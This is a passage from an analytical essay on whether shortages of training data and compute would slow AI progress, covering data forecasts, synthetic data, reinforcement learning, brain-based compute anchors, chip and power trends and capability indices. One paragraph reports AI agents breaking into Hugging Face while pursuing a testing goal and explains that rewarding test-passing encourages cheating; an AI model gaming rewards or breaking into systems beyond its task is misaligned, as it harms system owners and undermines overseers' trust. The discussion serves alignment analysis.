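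Much of that text is of poor quality. Villalobos and colleagues judged that, after removing duplicates, developers could use between 10% and 40% of it without making their models much worse. They then raised the figure because a model can train on the same text several times. For example, keeping a fifth of the text and training on it three times gives about 300 trillion tokens. *Will we run out of data?*, Epoch AI's summary of the revised paper, gives this as its central estimate, with a 90% interval from 100 trillion to 1,000 trillion.

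Training sets had been growing by a factor of 2.4 each year. If that continued, the largest would match the whole stock of text in about 2028, and very probably between 2026 and 2032. Training a model on that much text would take about 5 × 10²⁸ FLOP, roughly 1,300 times as much as Llama 3.1. The date moves up to 2027 if developers *overtrain* their models by a factor of five. Overtraining means training a smaller model on more text than the formula gives, so that the model is cheaper to run.

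In the 2022 version of this forecast, Villalobos and colleagues predicted that high-quality text would run out by 2024. They changed their estimate after other researchers found that carefully filtered web pages can be better training material than books and scientific papers, and that repeating data during training does little harm. Developers had learned to use more of the web, though the web itself hadn't grown much.

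Demand for training data may be growing more slowly than the forecast assumed. Llama was trained on 15.6 trillion tokens in 2024. If training sets had grown 2.4 times a year, as forecast, they would have reached about 90 trillion tokens by 2026. DeepSeek-V4, released this year, used 33 trillion, so growth was about 45% a year. At that rate, training sets wouldn't reach 300 trillion tokens until around 2032. But the 2026 figure comes from only one company, and the leading American developers don't publish theirs. Slower growth might also mean that good text is already getting harder to find.

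Several people in the industry have taken the limit seriously. Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, said in 2023 that there was a 10% chance a lack of data would stall scaling. Ilya Sutskever said in a conference talk in December 2024 that the field had reached "peak data", since there is only one internet. He saw this as a reason to look for new methods, and a year later he described an "age of research".

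### Stretching the supply

Finding more data may delay the limit only briefly. Social media and messaging apps hold a few quadrillion tokens, but most of those messages are private, and rival companies control them. Villalobos and colleagues calculate that using all of it would delay the limit by only about a year and a half. Video, images and audio might triple the supply, according to the news site The Decoder's account of Epoch AI's *Can AI scaling continue through 2030?*. If demand grows 2.4-fold a year, it would match that increase in fifteen months.

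Developers could also pay people to write. Ten million people typing 40 words a minute for eight hours every day would produce 70 trillion words in a year, about as much as the largest public archive of the web. Their wages would total hundreds of billions of dollars. If demand keeps growing this fast, doubling the stock of text would delay a shortage by less than ten months.

Developers could also train a bigger model on the same text. Epoch AI estimates that this could provide gains equivalent to about a hundredfold increase in compute before progress levelled off.

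The third way is repetition. Each pass through the training text is an *epoch*. The standard formula can't show how much extra epochs help because it treats a token the model has already seen exactly like a new one, as *Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining* (2026) points out. In *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models* (2023), Niklas Muennighoff and colleagues found that either repeating the text or adding more computer code could make up for losing as much as three quarters of it. Beyond that, extra epochs help less and less. In their results, repetition can make a dataset at most as useful as one between 3 and 15 times its size, and the higher figure would take an impractical number of epochs. The estimate of 300 trillion tokens already includes a gain from repetition, so we shouldn't count it again.

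Repeating the training data too many times makes a model worse. In *Pre-training under infinite compute*, Kim, Kotha and colleagues (2025) trained models on only 200 million tokens, with no limit on compute. After enough passes through the data, the models' error on new text (the loss) started to rise, because they were memorising the training text instead of learning general patterns. Making the models bigger eventually raised the loss too.

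Kim and colleagues then found two remedies. One was to strengthen *weight decay*, a setting that pulls parameters towards zero during training, which makes memorising harder. The best value was about thirty times the usual one, and with it performance kept improving as models got larger. The other was to train several models separately and average their predictions. They estimate that with both remedies, 200 million tokens could achieve what would otherwise take 5.17 times as much text, even with unlimited compute. A single small model trained to imitate a group of eight kept 83% of the benefit.

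The gain also appeared in a more practical test. Kim and colleagues took a pretrained model and trained it further on mathematical web pages. With their methods, training on 4 billion tokens gave better results than training on 73 billion with the usual approach.

Nobody knows whether these methods work as well at full size. Llama was trained on 78,000 times as much text as the models in the main experiments, and Kim and colleagues rely on extrapolation to argue that the gain would last. One theoretical paper cited in *What Is a Repeated Token Worth?* (2026) offers the encouraging result that larger datasets can be repeated more times, but it studies linear regression, which is far simpler than a language model.

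The table converts each of these gains into time, assuming that training sets would otherwise keep growing by a factor of 2.4 a year and compute by a factor of 4.

| Method | Gain | Time gained |
|---|---|---|
| Private messages and social media | A few quadrillion tokens, if usable | 1.5 years |
| Video, images and audio | 3 times the data | 1.3 years |
| Stronger weight decay and averaged models | 5.17 times the data, if it holds at full size | 1.9 years |
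| Bigger models on the same text | 100 times the compute | 3.3 years |

Together, the four methods would add eight years, moving the limit from 2028 to about 2036. Eight years is an overestimate, because the last two methods both get some of their gain from larger models, so their gains overlap. These methods could therefore support most of a ten-year forecast, but not another half-century of growth at this pace. Developers would need a source of data that grows along with their computing power to sustain that.

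### Can models write their own training text?

Models can generate plenty of *synthetic data*. Early in 2024, OpenAI's models were reportedly producing 100 billion words a day, or about 36 trillion a year, three times as many as Llama trained on. The question is whether a model can learn anything from text another model wrote.

Ilia Shumailov and colleagues found in 2023 that training each new model on the output of the last one makes the text more and more uniform and unrealistic, an effect known as *model collapse*. Rare facts and unusual styles disappear first. Suppose a fact appears in one of every thousand sentences that people write, and a model that has learned this frequency produces a thousand sentences. There is a 37% chance that none of them mentions the fact. If so, the next model, trained only on those sentences, cannot learn the fact, and neither can any model after it.

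This experiment is the main evidence for the worry about synthetic data that Cappelen and colleagues list. But its result depends on discarding the human text. In 2024, Matthias Gerstgrasser and colleagues found that keeping the original text and adding each generation's output to it prevents the collapse. In the example, the sentences that mention the fact would still be in the collection, however many new ones the models added. Villalobos and colleagues cite several other papers, including Shumailov's own, as evidence that mixing in human text helps.

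Developers have no reason to delete the human text they already have, so model collapse is a poor argument that progress will stop. The more serious problem is that avoiding collapse only stops a model from getting worse, and a model doesn't learn anything new by producing variations on what it has already learned. Some studies found diminishing or even negative returns from repeated training on synthetic data. *Data bottlenecks won’t prevent an intelligence explosion* (2026), from Forethought, a research group that studies the transition to advanced AI, still reports that purely synthetic data often does worse than a mixture that includes some human text.

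Synthetic data is useful for passing abilities from one model to another. Transformer's *A data bottleneck could slow the superintelligence race* describes how companies use the output of their largest models to train smaller, cheaper ones. To train a model more capable than their largest, companies need a way to pick out the largest model's better-than-usual outputs.

### When a program can check the answer

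In mathematics and programming, a computer can often pick out a model's correct solutions, because checking a solution is usually easier than finding one. The correct solutions that a model finds during reinforcement learning are new data that no person wrote, and checking them keeps errors from building up as they do in model collapse.

Some AI systems have learned without human examples, so a shortage of human data would not have held them back. AlphaZero, a program from the company DeepMind, learned chess by playing against itself and mastered it in four hours. AlphaGeometry later learned to solve geometry problems entirely from synthetic data.

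Recent evidence of continued progress comes from FrontierMath, a collection of difficult mathematics problems whose answers a program can check. When Epoch AI launched its hardest level, Tier 4, in July 2025, the best model solved about 5% of the 50 research-level problems. In September 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% on a corrected set, as the Chinese technology outlet QbitAI reported in *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!*.

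The two scores aren't strictly comparable, because Epoch had corrected the collection in June 2026 after finding errors in 42% of all FrontierMath problems, and the new Tier 4 had 43 problems. But even if 42% of the original Tier 4 had been unanswerable, a perfect model would still have scored 58%, so faulty problems can't explain most of the rise.

The supply of written research mathematics can't have grown much in fourteen months, so a shortage of human text evidently didn't prevent this progress. We can't tell from the scores how much of it came from reinforcement learning, since developers also used more compute and let models reason for longer. In *A Stargate for Data*, the blogger willdepue attributes much of the past year's visible progress to custom reinforcement learning tasks and specially collected text, and thinks this is why OpenAI has pulled ahead in mathematics and Anthropic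 in cybersecurity. This is an informed opinion, but no company has published the experiment that would test it.

Forethought distinguishes between the quantity, quality and coverage of data. More problems of a familiar kind add quantity, better solutions to them add quality, and examples of skills missing from the existing data add coverage. In mathematics, automatic checking can help produce plenty of data, sometimes including solutions better than any person's, but it doesn't work for skills that no program can check.

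### When nobody can mark the work quickly

Most paid work can't be checked against a known correct answer. A manager who reorganises a department may not know for a year whether it was a good idea, and even then may not know which decisions helped. This is why Brookings found gains mainly in fields with clear answers.

The length of a task matters as much as its vagueness. Suppose a model succeeds once in every thousand attempts. If a program can make and check an attempt in one second, the first success takes about 17 minutes on average. If each attempt takes a month, a thousand attempts take 83 years in sequence, or a month if a thousand organisations let the model experiment on them at once. The model also gets a correction at every token in pretraining, but after a month-long task it may get only a single pass or fail for tens of thousands of decisions.

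Driving is the usual example. As Transformer recounts, Narayanan and Kapoor point out that self-driving cars, like AlphaZero, have improved through repeated practice and correction, but have taken decades where AlphaZero took hours. A car can't learn by crashing a million times. A teenager learns to drive with about 20 hours of practice, far less than Waymo needed to train its cars.

Simulation helps, but people have to build the simulations. Peter McIntyre, whose company Trajectory Labs makes practice environments for several leading AI developers, told Transformer that this work depends on scarce human experts. For one project he needed people skilled at tricking models with hidden instructions, and there are "only so many" of them to hire. If a company goes too fast, he said, "you'll just produce slop". A model can't easily replace these experts, because it would already need to understand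 a messy situation to simulate it well.

Using a model to grade the attempts, as DeepSeek does, gives quick feedback on tasks without a definite answer. But if the grader misses a certain kind of mistake, training won't remove it and may encourage it. The model being trained learns to get higher grades, which only partly overlaps with doing the task well.

Paying experts is slower but more reliable. Forethought mentions reports that OpenAI has paid former investment bankers to build financial models as training examples. If a thousand people in each occupation wore cameras and recorded their screens for four months, they would produce more than 300 years of experience per occupation. Many employers would refuse because their knowledge keeps them ahead of competitors, and companies that sell AI to businesses now promise never to train on their customers' data. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel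 expects present methods to need "mind-stretching amounts" of such recordings for every skill.

How much this matters depends on whether models will keep needing so many examples. Forethought argues that they won't. The learning method behind AlphaZero worked for both chess and Go, even though a program trained on chess can't play Go. The design underlying language models also works for images and sound. Researchers could therefore develop a more efficient learning method on tasks where a program can check the results, then use it on tasks that provide little feedback. A few months of recordings might then be enough.

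The distinction is correct, and it shows that poor transfer in today's models need not be permanent. It doesn't show that anybody is close to finding the efficient method. Forethought is unsure how much the data efficiency of training has improved, and it accepts that a shortage of suitable data could significantly delay the automation of AI research. Its optimism about what comes afterwards relies on AI doing the research, but Tom Reed, a former researcher at the Centre for the Governance of AI, told Transformer that an automated researcher would probably be worst at finding new paradigms.

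### What a data limit would do to the argument

A shortage of data would defeat the argument for existential risk only if every substitute failed throughout the period the argument covers. That is very hard to believe over a century or more, given how little text people need to learn from. Epoch AI made the best-known forecast of a shortage, yet its *AI in 2030* says that finding enough data for the training runs of 2030 may be challenging but "should be surmountable", thanks to synthetic data and material other than text.

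A delay is much more plausible, and it matters most to people who expect extremely powerful AI within ten years. According to Transformer, the two sides in the current dispute mostly disagree about when the necessary breakthroughs will come. The optimists expect them soon after AI takes over the research, while the sceptics think they could take five years, twenty or longer. Many people who worry about AI would be glad if the sceptics were right. Daniel Kokotajlo, whose estimates appear above, compared moving his forecast back by a few years to getting a better prognosis from a doctor. (He has since moved it forward again by eleven months.)

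The evidence from mathematics suggests that a shortage of text may mostly redirect progress towards skills that a program can check. Some of these skills, such as hacking, are dangerous. A program can easily tell whether an attempt to break into a computer has worked, so reinforcement learning suits hacking nearly as well as it suits mathematics. It is poorly suited to teaching a system how to win a war or hold a political coalition together. We might therefore get AI that is far better than any person at breaking into computers but no better than an ordinary official at strategy. Whether such a system would be extremely powerful depends on how much it could achieve with those few skills.

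Shifting training from human text towards reinforcement learning could also make AI harder to align. Human text contains many examples of people keeping promises and stopping when asked. Rewarding a model for passing a test encourages any behaviour that passes, including cheating, unless the developers think to penalise it. The OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face were pursuing a testing goal. We would expect such behaviour if rewards for success had outweighed the habits learned from text, though one incident doesn't prove that reinforcement learning was to blame.

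If so, doubt about data could make one premise of the argument less likely and another more likely. Suppose that, in Carlsmith's calculation, a shortage of text cuts the chance that powerful AI is feasible by 2070 from 65% to 50%, but the methods developers use instead raise the chance that alignment is difficult from 40% to 52%. The total risk stays at about 5%. The 50% and 52% figures are invented, and a delay might give safety researchers enough time to offset the added difficulty. But a sceptic who lowers only the first figure is assuming that the way developers get round the shortage doesn't affect how difficult alignment is.

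Almost every way around a shortage of training text uses more compute. Training bigger models takes more, as does training several models and averaging them. Reinforcement learning uses it on thousands of attempts, most of which fail. By some guesses, AI companies already devote about a fifth of their compute to generating data. A company can use compute to make up for a lack of text only as long as it can get the chips and the electricity to run them.

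## Is there enough compute?

Whether there is enough compute depends on how much extremely powerful AI needs and how much developers can get. Nobody has built such a system, so researchers have estimated its compute needs from the human brain.

### How much does a brain compute?

*How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?* (Carlsmith 2020) estimates how fast a computer would have to be to do what a brain does. One method counts the signals between brain cells. A brain has 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁵ synapses, the junctions where one cell signals to another, and each carries 0.1 to 1 signals per second, which makes 10¹³ to 10¹⁵ signals per second. If a computer needs 1 to 100 FLOP to imitate the effect of each signal, it needs 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ FLOP per second.

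Another method uses the brain's energy consumption to set a very loose upper limit. Erasing one bit of information takes a minimum amount of energy at a given temperature, so a brain running on 20 watts can't erase more than about 7 × 10²¹ bits a second. In his summary for Open Philanthropy, Carlsmith judged it more likely than not that 10¹⁵ FLOP per second is enough to match the brain, provided somebody writes the right software.

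One H100, the Nvidia chip that AI companies bought in bulk in 2023 and 2024, performs about 10¹⁵ FLOP per second. It cost roughly $30,000, according to Epoch AI, and the electricity to run and cool it costs about 15 cents an hour at the prices data centres pay. On Carlsmith's highest figure, matching the human brain would take a hundred of these chips, and their electricity would cost $15 an hour, which is still less than many people earn.

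Matching the brain would also take a lot of memory. If each synapse stores even one byte, a brain holds at least 100 trillion bytes, and storing that much would take more than a thousand H100s. The figure of 1 to 100 FLOP per signal is partly a guess, because neuroscientists don't know how much of a cell's chemistry matters to thinking.

The cyberneticist Heylighen (2026) makes the opposite claim in *The Evolutionary Origin of Values*, that no physical computer would be enough to optimise a goal in the real world. Stories about superintelligence assume a machine that can do this, but it would have to compare possible outcomes, and their number explodes as circumstances interact. This is a good argument against a perfect optimiser. But people have conquered continents without being able to compare all the outcomes, so an AI might not need to be a perfect optimiser to be dangerous.

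### From running a brain to training one

Ajeya Cotra, then also at Open Philanthropy, extended this reasoning to training in *Forecasting TAI with Biological Anchors* (2020). Thirty years is about 10⁹ seconds, so on Carlsmith's central figure a person's brain does about 10²⁴ FLOP by adulthood, which is the *lifetime anchor*. The *evolution anchor* is the total computation done by all our ancestors' nervous systems, about 10⁴¹ FLOP. Cotra put most weight on estimates in between, which assume a neural network that takes about as much compute to run as a brain and is trained with known methods. Her median date for AI as transformative as the Industrial Revolution was about 2050, and in 2022 she moved it to about 2040.

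Yudkowsky objected that brains and programs use calculation so differently that the amount one needs is no guide to the amount the other needs. He pointed out that the roboticist Hans Moravec had reasoned similarly in 1988 and expected human-level machines around 2010. A simpler problem is that the two anchors differ by a factor of 10¹⁷, so the forecast depends mostly on how much weight the forecaster gives to each.

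Developers have since passed the lifetime anchor. The largest training run that Epoch AI knew of in 2026, for xAI's Grok 4, took about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, which is 500 times the central lifetime figure and five times the highest. Grok 4 can't do everything that a thirty-year-old can, so present methods evidently need more compute than a brain does. A better method could still need only as much as the lifetime anchor estimates. The evolution anchor has little practical use, because the largest data centre in the world would need about three trillion years to do 10⁴¹ FLOP.

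So the brain supports the claim that we already have enough compute for general intelligence, given the right algorithm. But neither the brain nor any other evidence shows how much compute today's algorithms would need.

### The 2024 forecast

*Can AI scaling continue through 2030?* (Epoch AI, 2024) examined whether frontier training runs could physically keep growing at their recent rate of about fourfold a year until the end of the decade, given limits on power, chips, data and latency. It concluded that runs of about 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP, some 10,000 times the size of GPT-4's, would probably be possible by then.

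| Limit | Expected supply by 2030 | Largest training run it allows (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|
| Power at one site | 1 to 5 gigawatts | 10²⁸ to 3 × 10²⁹ |
| Power across several sites | 2 to 45 gigawatts | 2 × 10²⁸ to 2 × 10³⁰ |
| Chips for training | 20 to 400 million H100-equivalents | 10²⁹ to 5 × 10³⁰ |
| Latency | – | 3 × 10³⁰ to 10³² |

Power was the tightest constraint. Llama 3.1 was trained on 16,000 H100s, which needed 27 megawatts. A run of 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP is about 5,000 times larger, but Epoch expected chips to become four times as energy-efficient, 8-bit arithmetic to double that efficiency, and runs to last three times as long. The larger run would therefore need about 200 times as much power, or 6 gigawatts, roughly the output of six large nuclear reactors.

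Time is a bigger obstacle than money to supplying the electricity. In the United States a new transmission line takes about ten years, a new power station waits around five years for a grid connection, and a transformer can take two years to arrive. Epoch calculated that if developers paid for their own power stations, this would add only about 40% to the cost of the chips by 2030.

Chips have a different bottleneck. The factories that print them had spare capacity, but two later steps did not: packaging, which joins the processor to its memory, and making the fast memory itself.

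Latency is the delay while chips wait for one another. In training, the software updates the parameters after each batch of text and can't start the next batch until the update is finished. If a company linked data centres across the United States with an 11,000-kilometre loop of optical fibre, a signal would take 55 milliseconds to go round. Each update would need two trips round the loop, so a 300-day run could fit in about 240 million updates. With 60 million tokens in a batch, the run could still use about 6 × 10³¹ FLOP, three hundred times the forecast. Latency will eventually limit training runs, but power or chips will run short first.

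### How the forecast looks in late 2026

Grok 4, released in July 2025, was on schedule. A training run of 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP would take about 400 times as much compute, which would be reached in late 2029 if compute keeps growing fourfold a year. We can't tell whether the largest runs since Grok 4 have kept up, because the leading companies no longer publish their compute figures.

According to Epoch AI, the record for computing power at a single site has doubled every seven months since August 2024, rising from about 100,000 H100-equivalents at xAI's Colossus 1 to about 1.1 million at its successor, Colossus 2. *Trends in AI Supercomputers*, a 2025 paper on earlier machines, found a doubling time of nine months between 2019 and 2025, so construction has sped up. The largest sites now draw about a gigawatt, the bottom of the range that Epoch gave for 2030. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* reports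 that the record for power has doubled every ten months, a pace that would take one site to 5 gigawatts in 2028.

Known plans are a little less ambitious. The largest site on Epoch's list for January 2028 is Meta's Hyperion, with 3.7 million H100-equivalents. Going from 1.1 million to 3.7 million in eighteen months means doubling every ten months. Companies may still announce something bigger. Even at that slower pace, a site would reach 20 million H100-equivalents around the start of 2030, and a run of 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP needs about that many.

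Hyperion has also weakened one argument for a slowdown. Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* argued that bigger projects take longer to build, and gave Hyperion, then due in late 2029 or 2030, as an example. Fourfold annual growth requires a tenfold increase every twenty months, so a company that needs four years for each tenfold step falls behind unless it starts the next step early. But an Epoch AI newsletter (2025) later reported that companies can build gigawatt sites in two years or less, and Hyperion is now expected about two years earlier.

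AI chip production has grown greatly. In 2024 the industry expected to ship 1.5 to 2 million H100s for the year. According to Epoch AI's *AI scaling*, Broadcom alone shipped the equivalent of 2 million H100s in the third quarter of 2026, as TPUs it makes with Google. But the total computing power of new AI chips grows about 2.5-fold a year, well below the growth in compute used for training runs. Epoch AI estimates that training compute was growing about sixfold a year in 2023, and finds hints of further slowing since then that are not statistically significant.

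A few companies can increase their compute faster than the world total grows for a while, by taking a larger share of it. OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI together used 20% to 30% of the world's AI compute in 2025. If their compute grew fourfold a year and the world total grew 2.5-fold, they would be using all of it by about 2028. After that, their compute could grow only as fast as the chip industry increased the total.

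AI companies also have to divide their chips between training models and serving customers. Epoch AI found that electricity use was split roughly equally between training, experiments and running finished models. In May 2026, it reported in its newsletter that demand for tokens seemed to be growing much faster than the capacity to produce them, and asked whether a "compute crunch" was coming.

### Who pays?

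Anthropic's spending on compute reached nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, or close to $40 billion a year, up from $433 million in the whole of 2023. According to Epoch AI, that spending is growing fourfold a year. Three more years at that rate would take this one company's spending past $2.5 trillion a year, about 9% of American GDP. PYMNTS's *AI Supercomputers May Run Into Power Constraints by 2030* reports a less extreme extrapolation, in which the leading supercomputer of June 2030 costs $200 billion and needs 9 gigawatts. A very rich company could pay that once, but could not pay ten times as much two years later.

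If budgets level off around 2029, compute can then grow only as fast as the amount of computation each dollar buys, which doubles every two years. A fourfold annual increase is a doubling every six months, so growth would become four times slower. *Slowdown After 2028*, an essay, similarly estimates that growth would become three to four times slower. It concludes that repeating the growth since ChatGPT would take 20 to 25 years, and that some crucial abilities might therefore be decades away.

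Epoch AI still expects exponential growth to continue to 2030. It says the most likely causes of a break in the trend include a shift in investor sentiment, tight regulation, and shortages of chips or energy. Investor sentiment is the hardest of these to forecast because it depends on whether AI earns enough to pay for the next data centre.

### A million times more compute

Even if the compute arrives, each further improvement takes more of it. In 2020, researchers at OpenAI found that a language model's error in predicting text falls roughly in proportion to compute raised to the power −0.05. To halve the error, a developer must multiply compute by

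2^(1/0.05) = 2²⁰ ≈ 1,000,000.

If compute grows fourfold a year, that takes ten years. Returns this poor would normally count as evidence against a technology, yet scaling has produced the most impressive AI so far. The Oxford philosopher Toby Ord (2025) calls this *the scaling paradox*.

Part of the explanation is that the formula treats all of the loss as removable, whereas the later formula from Hoffmann and colleagues separates out the part that even a perfect predictor would have. If a developer divides compute optimally between parameters and text, the avoidable part falls as compute to the power −αβ/(α + β), or about −0.15 with the published constants and −0.18 with the corrected ones. Halving the avoidable part takes 50 to 90 times the compute, about three years' growth. The rest of the explanation is that people pay for abilities, which can improve a lot while the average loss barely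 changes.

Ord's later work is a more serious challenge to forecasts for this decade because it concerns reinforcement learning, which has driven much of the recent progress. From charts that OpenAI published for its reasoning models, he estimated that multiplying the compute for reinforcement learning by 10,000 raised scores about as much as letting the model use 100 times more compute on each answer. Reinforcement learning began as a tiny part of training, so companies could expand it a millionfold while at most doubling the total cost. If Ord is right, they can't get a similar gain as cheaply again, because another millionfold expansion would cost about a million times as much.

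He adds that much of the benefit comes from models writing longer chains of reasoning. A company pays for pretraining once, but it pays for long reasoning every time somebody uses the model. Some versions of the argument for existential risk rely on huge numbers of AI systems working at once, and there can't be that many if each is expensive to run.

Epoch AI's reply is that the cost of any given level of performance doesn't stay high for long. Depending on the level, it has fallen between 9-fold and 900-fold a year, by Epoch AI's estimate. A recent example comes from OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, where the company says that its new model outscored GPT-6 Astra, then less than three months old, on a test of professional work at under a third of the cost. (These are the seller's own figures.)

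Both claims can be true, because Ord is describing the price of reaching a new level of ability, and Epoch is describing the price of a level already reached. If the dangerous abilities are ones that no AI has reached yet, they will probably be expensive when they first appear, and there will be few copies of the systems that have them. On Epoch's figures, that might last only a year or two.

Prices are already low enough to make running large numbers of AIs plausible. OpenAI charges $40 for a million tokens of GPT-6.2 Astra's output. That is about 750,000 words, which a person typing 40 words a minute would need 312 hours to produce, so the price is about 13 cents per hour of typing. If the model writes a hundred tokens of reasoning for every token of its answer, the price rises to about $13 an hour.

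### Are chips near a physical limit?

Tim Dettmers, a researcher at Carnegie Mellon University who works on making models run on less hardware, argued in *Why AGI Will Not Happen* (2025) that the trend in chips is about to end. He reasons that a processor has to fetch numbers from memory before it can use them, and moving data takes more time and energy the further it travels. As processors get faster, they spend more time waiting for data. Dettmers thinks recent gains have come from features a designer can add only once, such as faster memory, circuits built for multiplying matrices, and numbers stored in fewer bits. Each step from 16 bits to 8 and then to 4 roughly doubles the speed, but there isn't much left to gain below 4.

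Dettmers is right about the number of bits, and Epoch's 2024 forecast also counted on that gain only once. But he expected the other improvements to be nearly exhausted, and so far they haven't been. In the year to November 2026, the world's capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold while raw computing power grew 2.6-fold, according to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*. Epoch's measure of capacity accounts for memory and communication between chips, which Dettmers expected to hold back progress but which have improved faster than arithmetic.

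Physics allows better hardware. On Carlsmith's central estimate, the brain does 10¹⁵ FLOP per second on 20 watts. An H100 needs 1,700 watts to do the same, including its cooling and other equipment, so the brain is 85 times more efficient. Chips have been getting about 28% more efficient each year, and at that rate they would close the gap in eighteen years. On Carlsmith's lowest estimate, the H100 already matches the brain's efficiency, so the brain can't serve as proof that chips can improve further.

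### Have the limits shown up yet?

If any of these limits had begun to bite, we would expect AI to be improving more slowly. Single tests are a poor way to check, because models go from failing a test to nearly perfect scores within a year or two. Epoch therefore combines many of them into the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). Epoch AI's *Methodology* explains that the index borrows from educational testing, where examiners need to compare students who sat different papers. Each model has a capability *C*, and each test has a difficulty *D* and a slope *k*. The expected score is

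1 / (1 + *e*^(−*k*(*C* − *D*))).

A model whose capability equals a test's difficulty should score 50%. A computer finds the capability and difficulty values that best fit all the known results at once. The scale is arbitrary, with Claude 3.5 Sonnet set at 130 and GPT-5 at 150, but Epoch AI intends a ten-point difference to mean the same anywhere on it.

| Model | Release | ECI |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 126 |
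| o1 | December 2024 | 143 |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 150 |
| GPT-5.5 Pro | April 2026 | 162 |
| GPT-6 Astra | September 2026 | 167 |

Epoch AI calculates that the best score has risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024, compared with 6 for models without long reasoning. Its *AI capabilities progress has sped up* estimates that progress sped up by 90% in April 2024. The 17-point rise from GPT-5 to GPT-6 Astra took 13 months, slightly faster than the trend. Two newer models, GPT-6.2 Astra and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, now have the highest scores.

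We can also use the index to check the Brookings claim that scaling had hit a wall. When the commentary appeared in July 2025, the best model scored about 147, and the record has since risen by about 20 points. The claim was wrong as a forecast for AI in general, but partly right about models that answer without long reasoning, which were improving at less than half the pace.

The index has weaknesses. Developers can train for the tests, and any one model's score is uncertain by about three points either way. *A four axis Bayesian Epoch Capabilities Index* argues against using a single number at all, because most people do nearly perfectly on visual puzzles and badly on graduate-level science questions, many models do the reverse, and no single scale can rank both correctly. Epoch AI also gave six models, including the two that now lead the index, real tasks from its own office, and none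 met the standard it expects of an employee. A rising index shows that AI keeps getting better at tests, but this doesn't establish that AI is getting close to being extremely powerful.

A straight line on this index is also consistent with diminishing returns. Training compute has grown four- or fivefold each year to produce the same fourteen-point gain. The limits haven't shown up on the index because spending has kept growing.

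### Better algorithms

Spending can't be the whole explanation, however. Llama 3.1 scores 129. DeepSeek-V4, released 21 months later, scores 149, although its pretraining took about a quarter as much compute. The comparison somewhat overstates DeepSeek's efficiency, because it ignores the compute used for reinforcement learning and long reasoning, and Epoch suspects that developers of downloadable models train harder for the tests. But a twenty-point gain on less pretraining compute is hard to explain without better methods and data.

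Researchers measure this *algorithmic efficiency* by how quickly the compute needed for a fixed result falls. In 2024 Epoch AI estimated that the compute needed halves about every eight months, with a range of five to fourteen months. That is a 2.8-fold improvement a year, with a range from 1.8-fold to more than fivefold. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), the paper that introduced the method behind the index, derives a rate from test scores instead and reports that it agrees with earlier work.

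In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025), Gundlach and colleagues cast doubt on what these averages mean. Earlier estimates implied a 22,000-fold gain in algorithmic efficiency between 2012 and 2023. When they tested the main innovations one at a time on small models, they could account for less than a 100-fold gain, even with a generous allowance for the innovations they hadn't tested. Most of the rest came from replacing an older design with the transformer, on which language models are built, and the advantage of that change grows with the size of the model. So part of the apparent gain from better algorithms appeared only because companies were also buying more hardware. If compute stops growing quickly, measured algorithmic progress may slow too.

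### If growth slows after 2030

The table below combines these figures into a rough projection of *effective compute*, which is the amount of compute multiplied by the efficiency of the algorithms. In the first column of numbers, growth continues at about the current pace. In the second, budgets level off and only cheaper chips add compute. In the third, algorithms also improve more slowly. The last row converts effective compute into index points, on the crude assumption that today's rate will hold.

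| Yearly growth | Now | Budgets level off | Algorithms slow too |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compute | 4× | 1.4× | 1.4× |
| Algorithms | 3× | 3× | 1.5× |
| Effective compute | 12× | 4.2× | 2.1× |
| ECI points a year | 14 | 8 | 4 |

This is a serious problem for anyone who expects extremely powerful AI by 2036. The six years after 2030 would bring only as much progress as three and a half years do now, or less than two in the worse case. Most of the chance of building such AI would therefore fall before about 2030, while compute is still growing fast. If it hasn't arrived by the early 2030s, supporters of the decade version should substantially lower their estimate for the following years, instead of moving the same forecast to a later date.

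A slowdown in compute growth in the 2030s would weaken the century version of the case very little. If compute doubled every two years, repeating the growth of the past seven years or so would take 27 years, and that could still happen more than twice within the century. If chips stopped improving, developers would have to find more efficient algorithms, and Carlsmith's estimate suggests that hardware wouldn't stop them. The slowdown makes no difference over thousands of years, and it has no bearing on MIRI's claim about what happens if anyone builds a superintelligence.

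A slowdown would also make some remedies easier. MIRI's proposed off switch depends on governments tracking hardware, and for now the largest training runs need sites that are very hard to hide and that few countries have. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei's data centre in Inner Mongolia has 7% of the computing capacity of Colossus 2. But as long as algorithms improve threefold a year, the compute needed for a given result falls about 240-fold in five years, so a government that wants to control that result has to track smaller and smaller sites.

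All three columns leave out the possibility that algorithms will improve faster than in recent years, when people did most of the research.

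## Can AI research done by AI get round the limits?

AI systems can help find algorithms that get more out of the same chips. Suppose a company has enough chips to run 1,000 AI researchers. If they discover how to run themselves on half the compute, the company can run 2,000, who should find the next improvement sooner. Progress that accelerates in this way, without more hardware, is called a *software intelligence explosion*. It would let AI keep improving quickly after spending on chips had levelled off, and the AI researchers might also find methods that learn from less text.

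AI already helps to improve AI, though only slightly. *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (Whitfill and Wu, 2025) reports that AlphaEvolve, a Google DeepMind system, found better algorithms that cut the time it takes to train a language model by 1%. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) explains that progress could slow down even if AI did all the research, because each improvement might be harder to find than the last. A machine able to design better machines would therefore not necessarily set off an intelligence explosion, although I. J. Good thought it "unquestionably" would.

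### When does the loop speed up?

Economists use a growth equation to weigh extra researchers against harder problems:

rate of improvement = δ × *R*^λ × *A*^(1 − β)

*A* is the efficiency of the software, meaning how much it achieves with a given amount of compute, and *R* is research effort. The exponent λ is below 1 if people working at the same time duplicate one another's work. β measures how fast ideas get harder to find as the software improves, and δ only sets the units. The outcome depends on the ratio λ/β, usually called *r*, which is the number of times efficiency doubles when cumulative research effort doubles.

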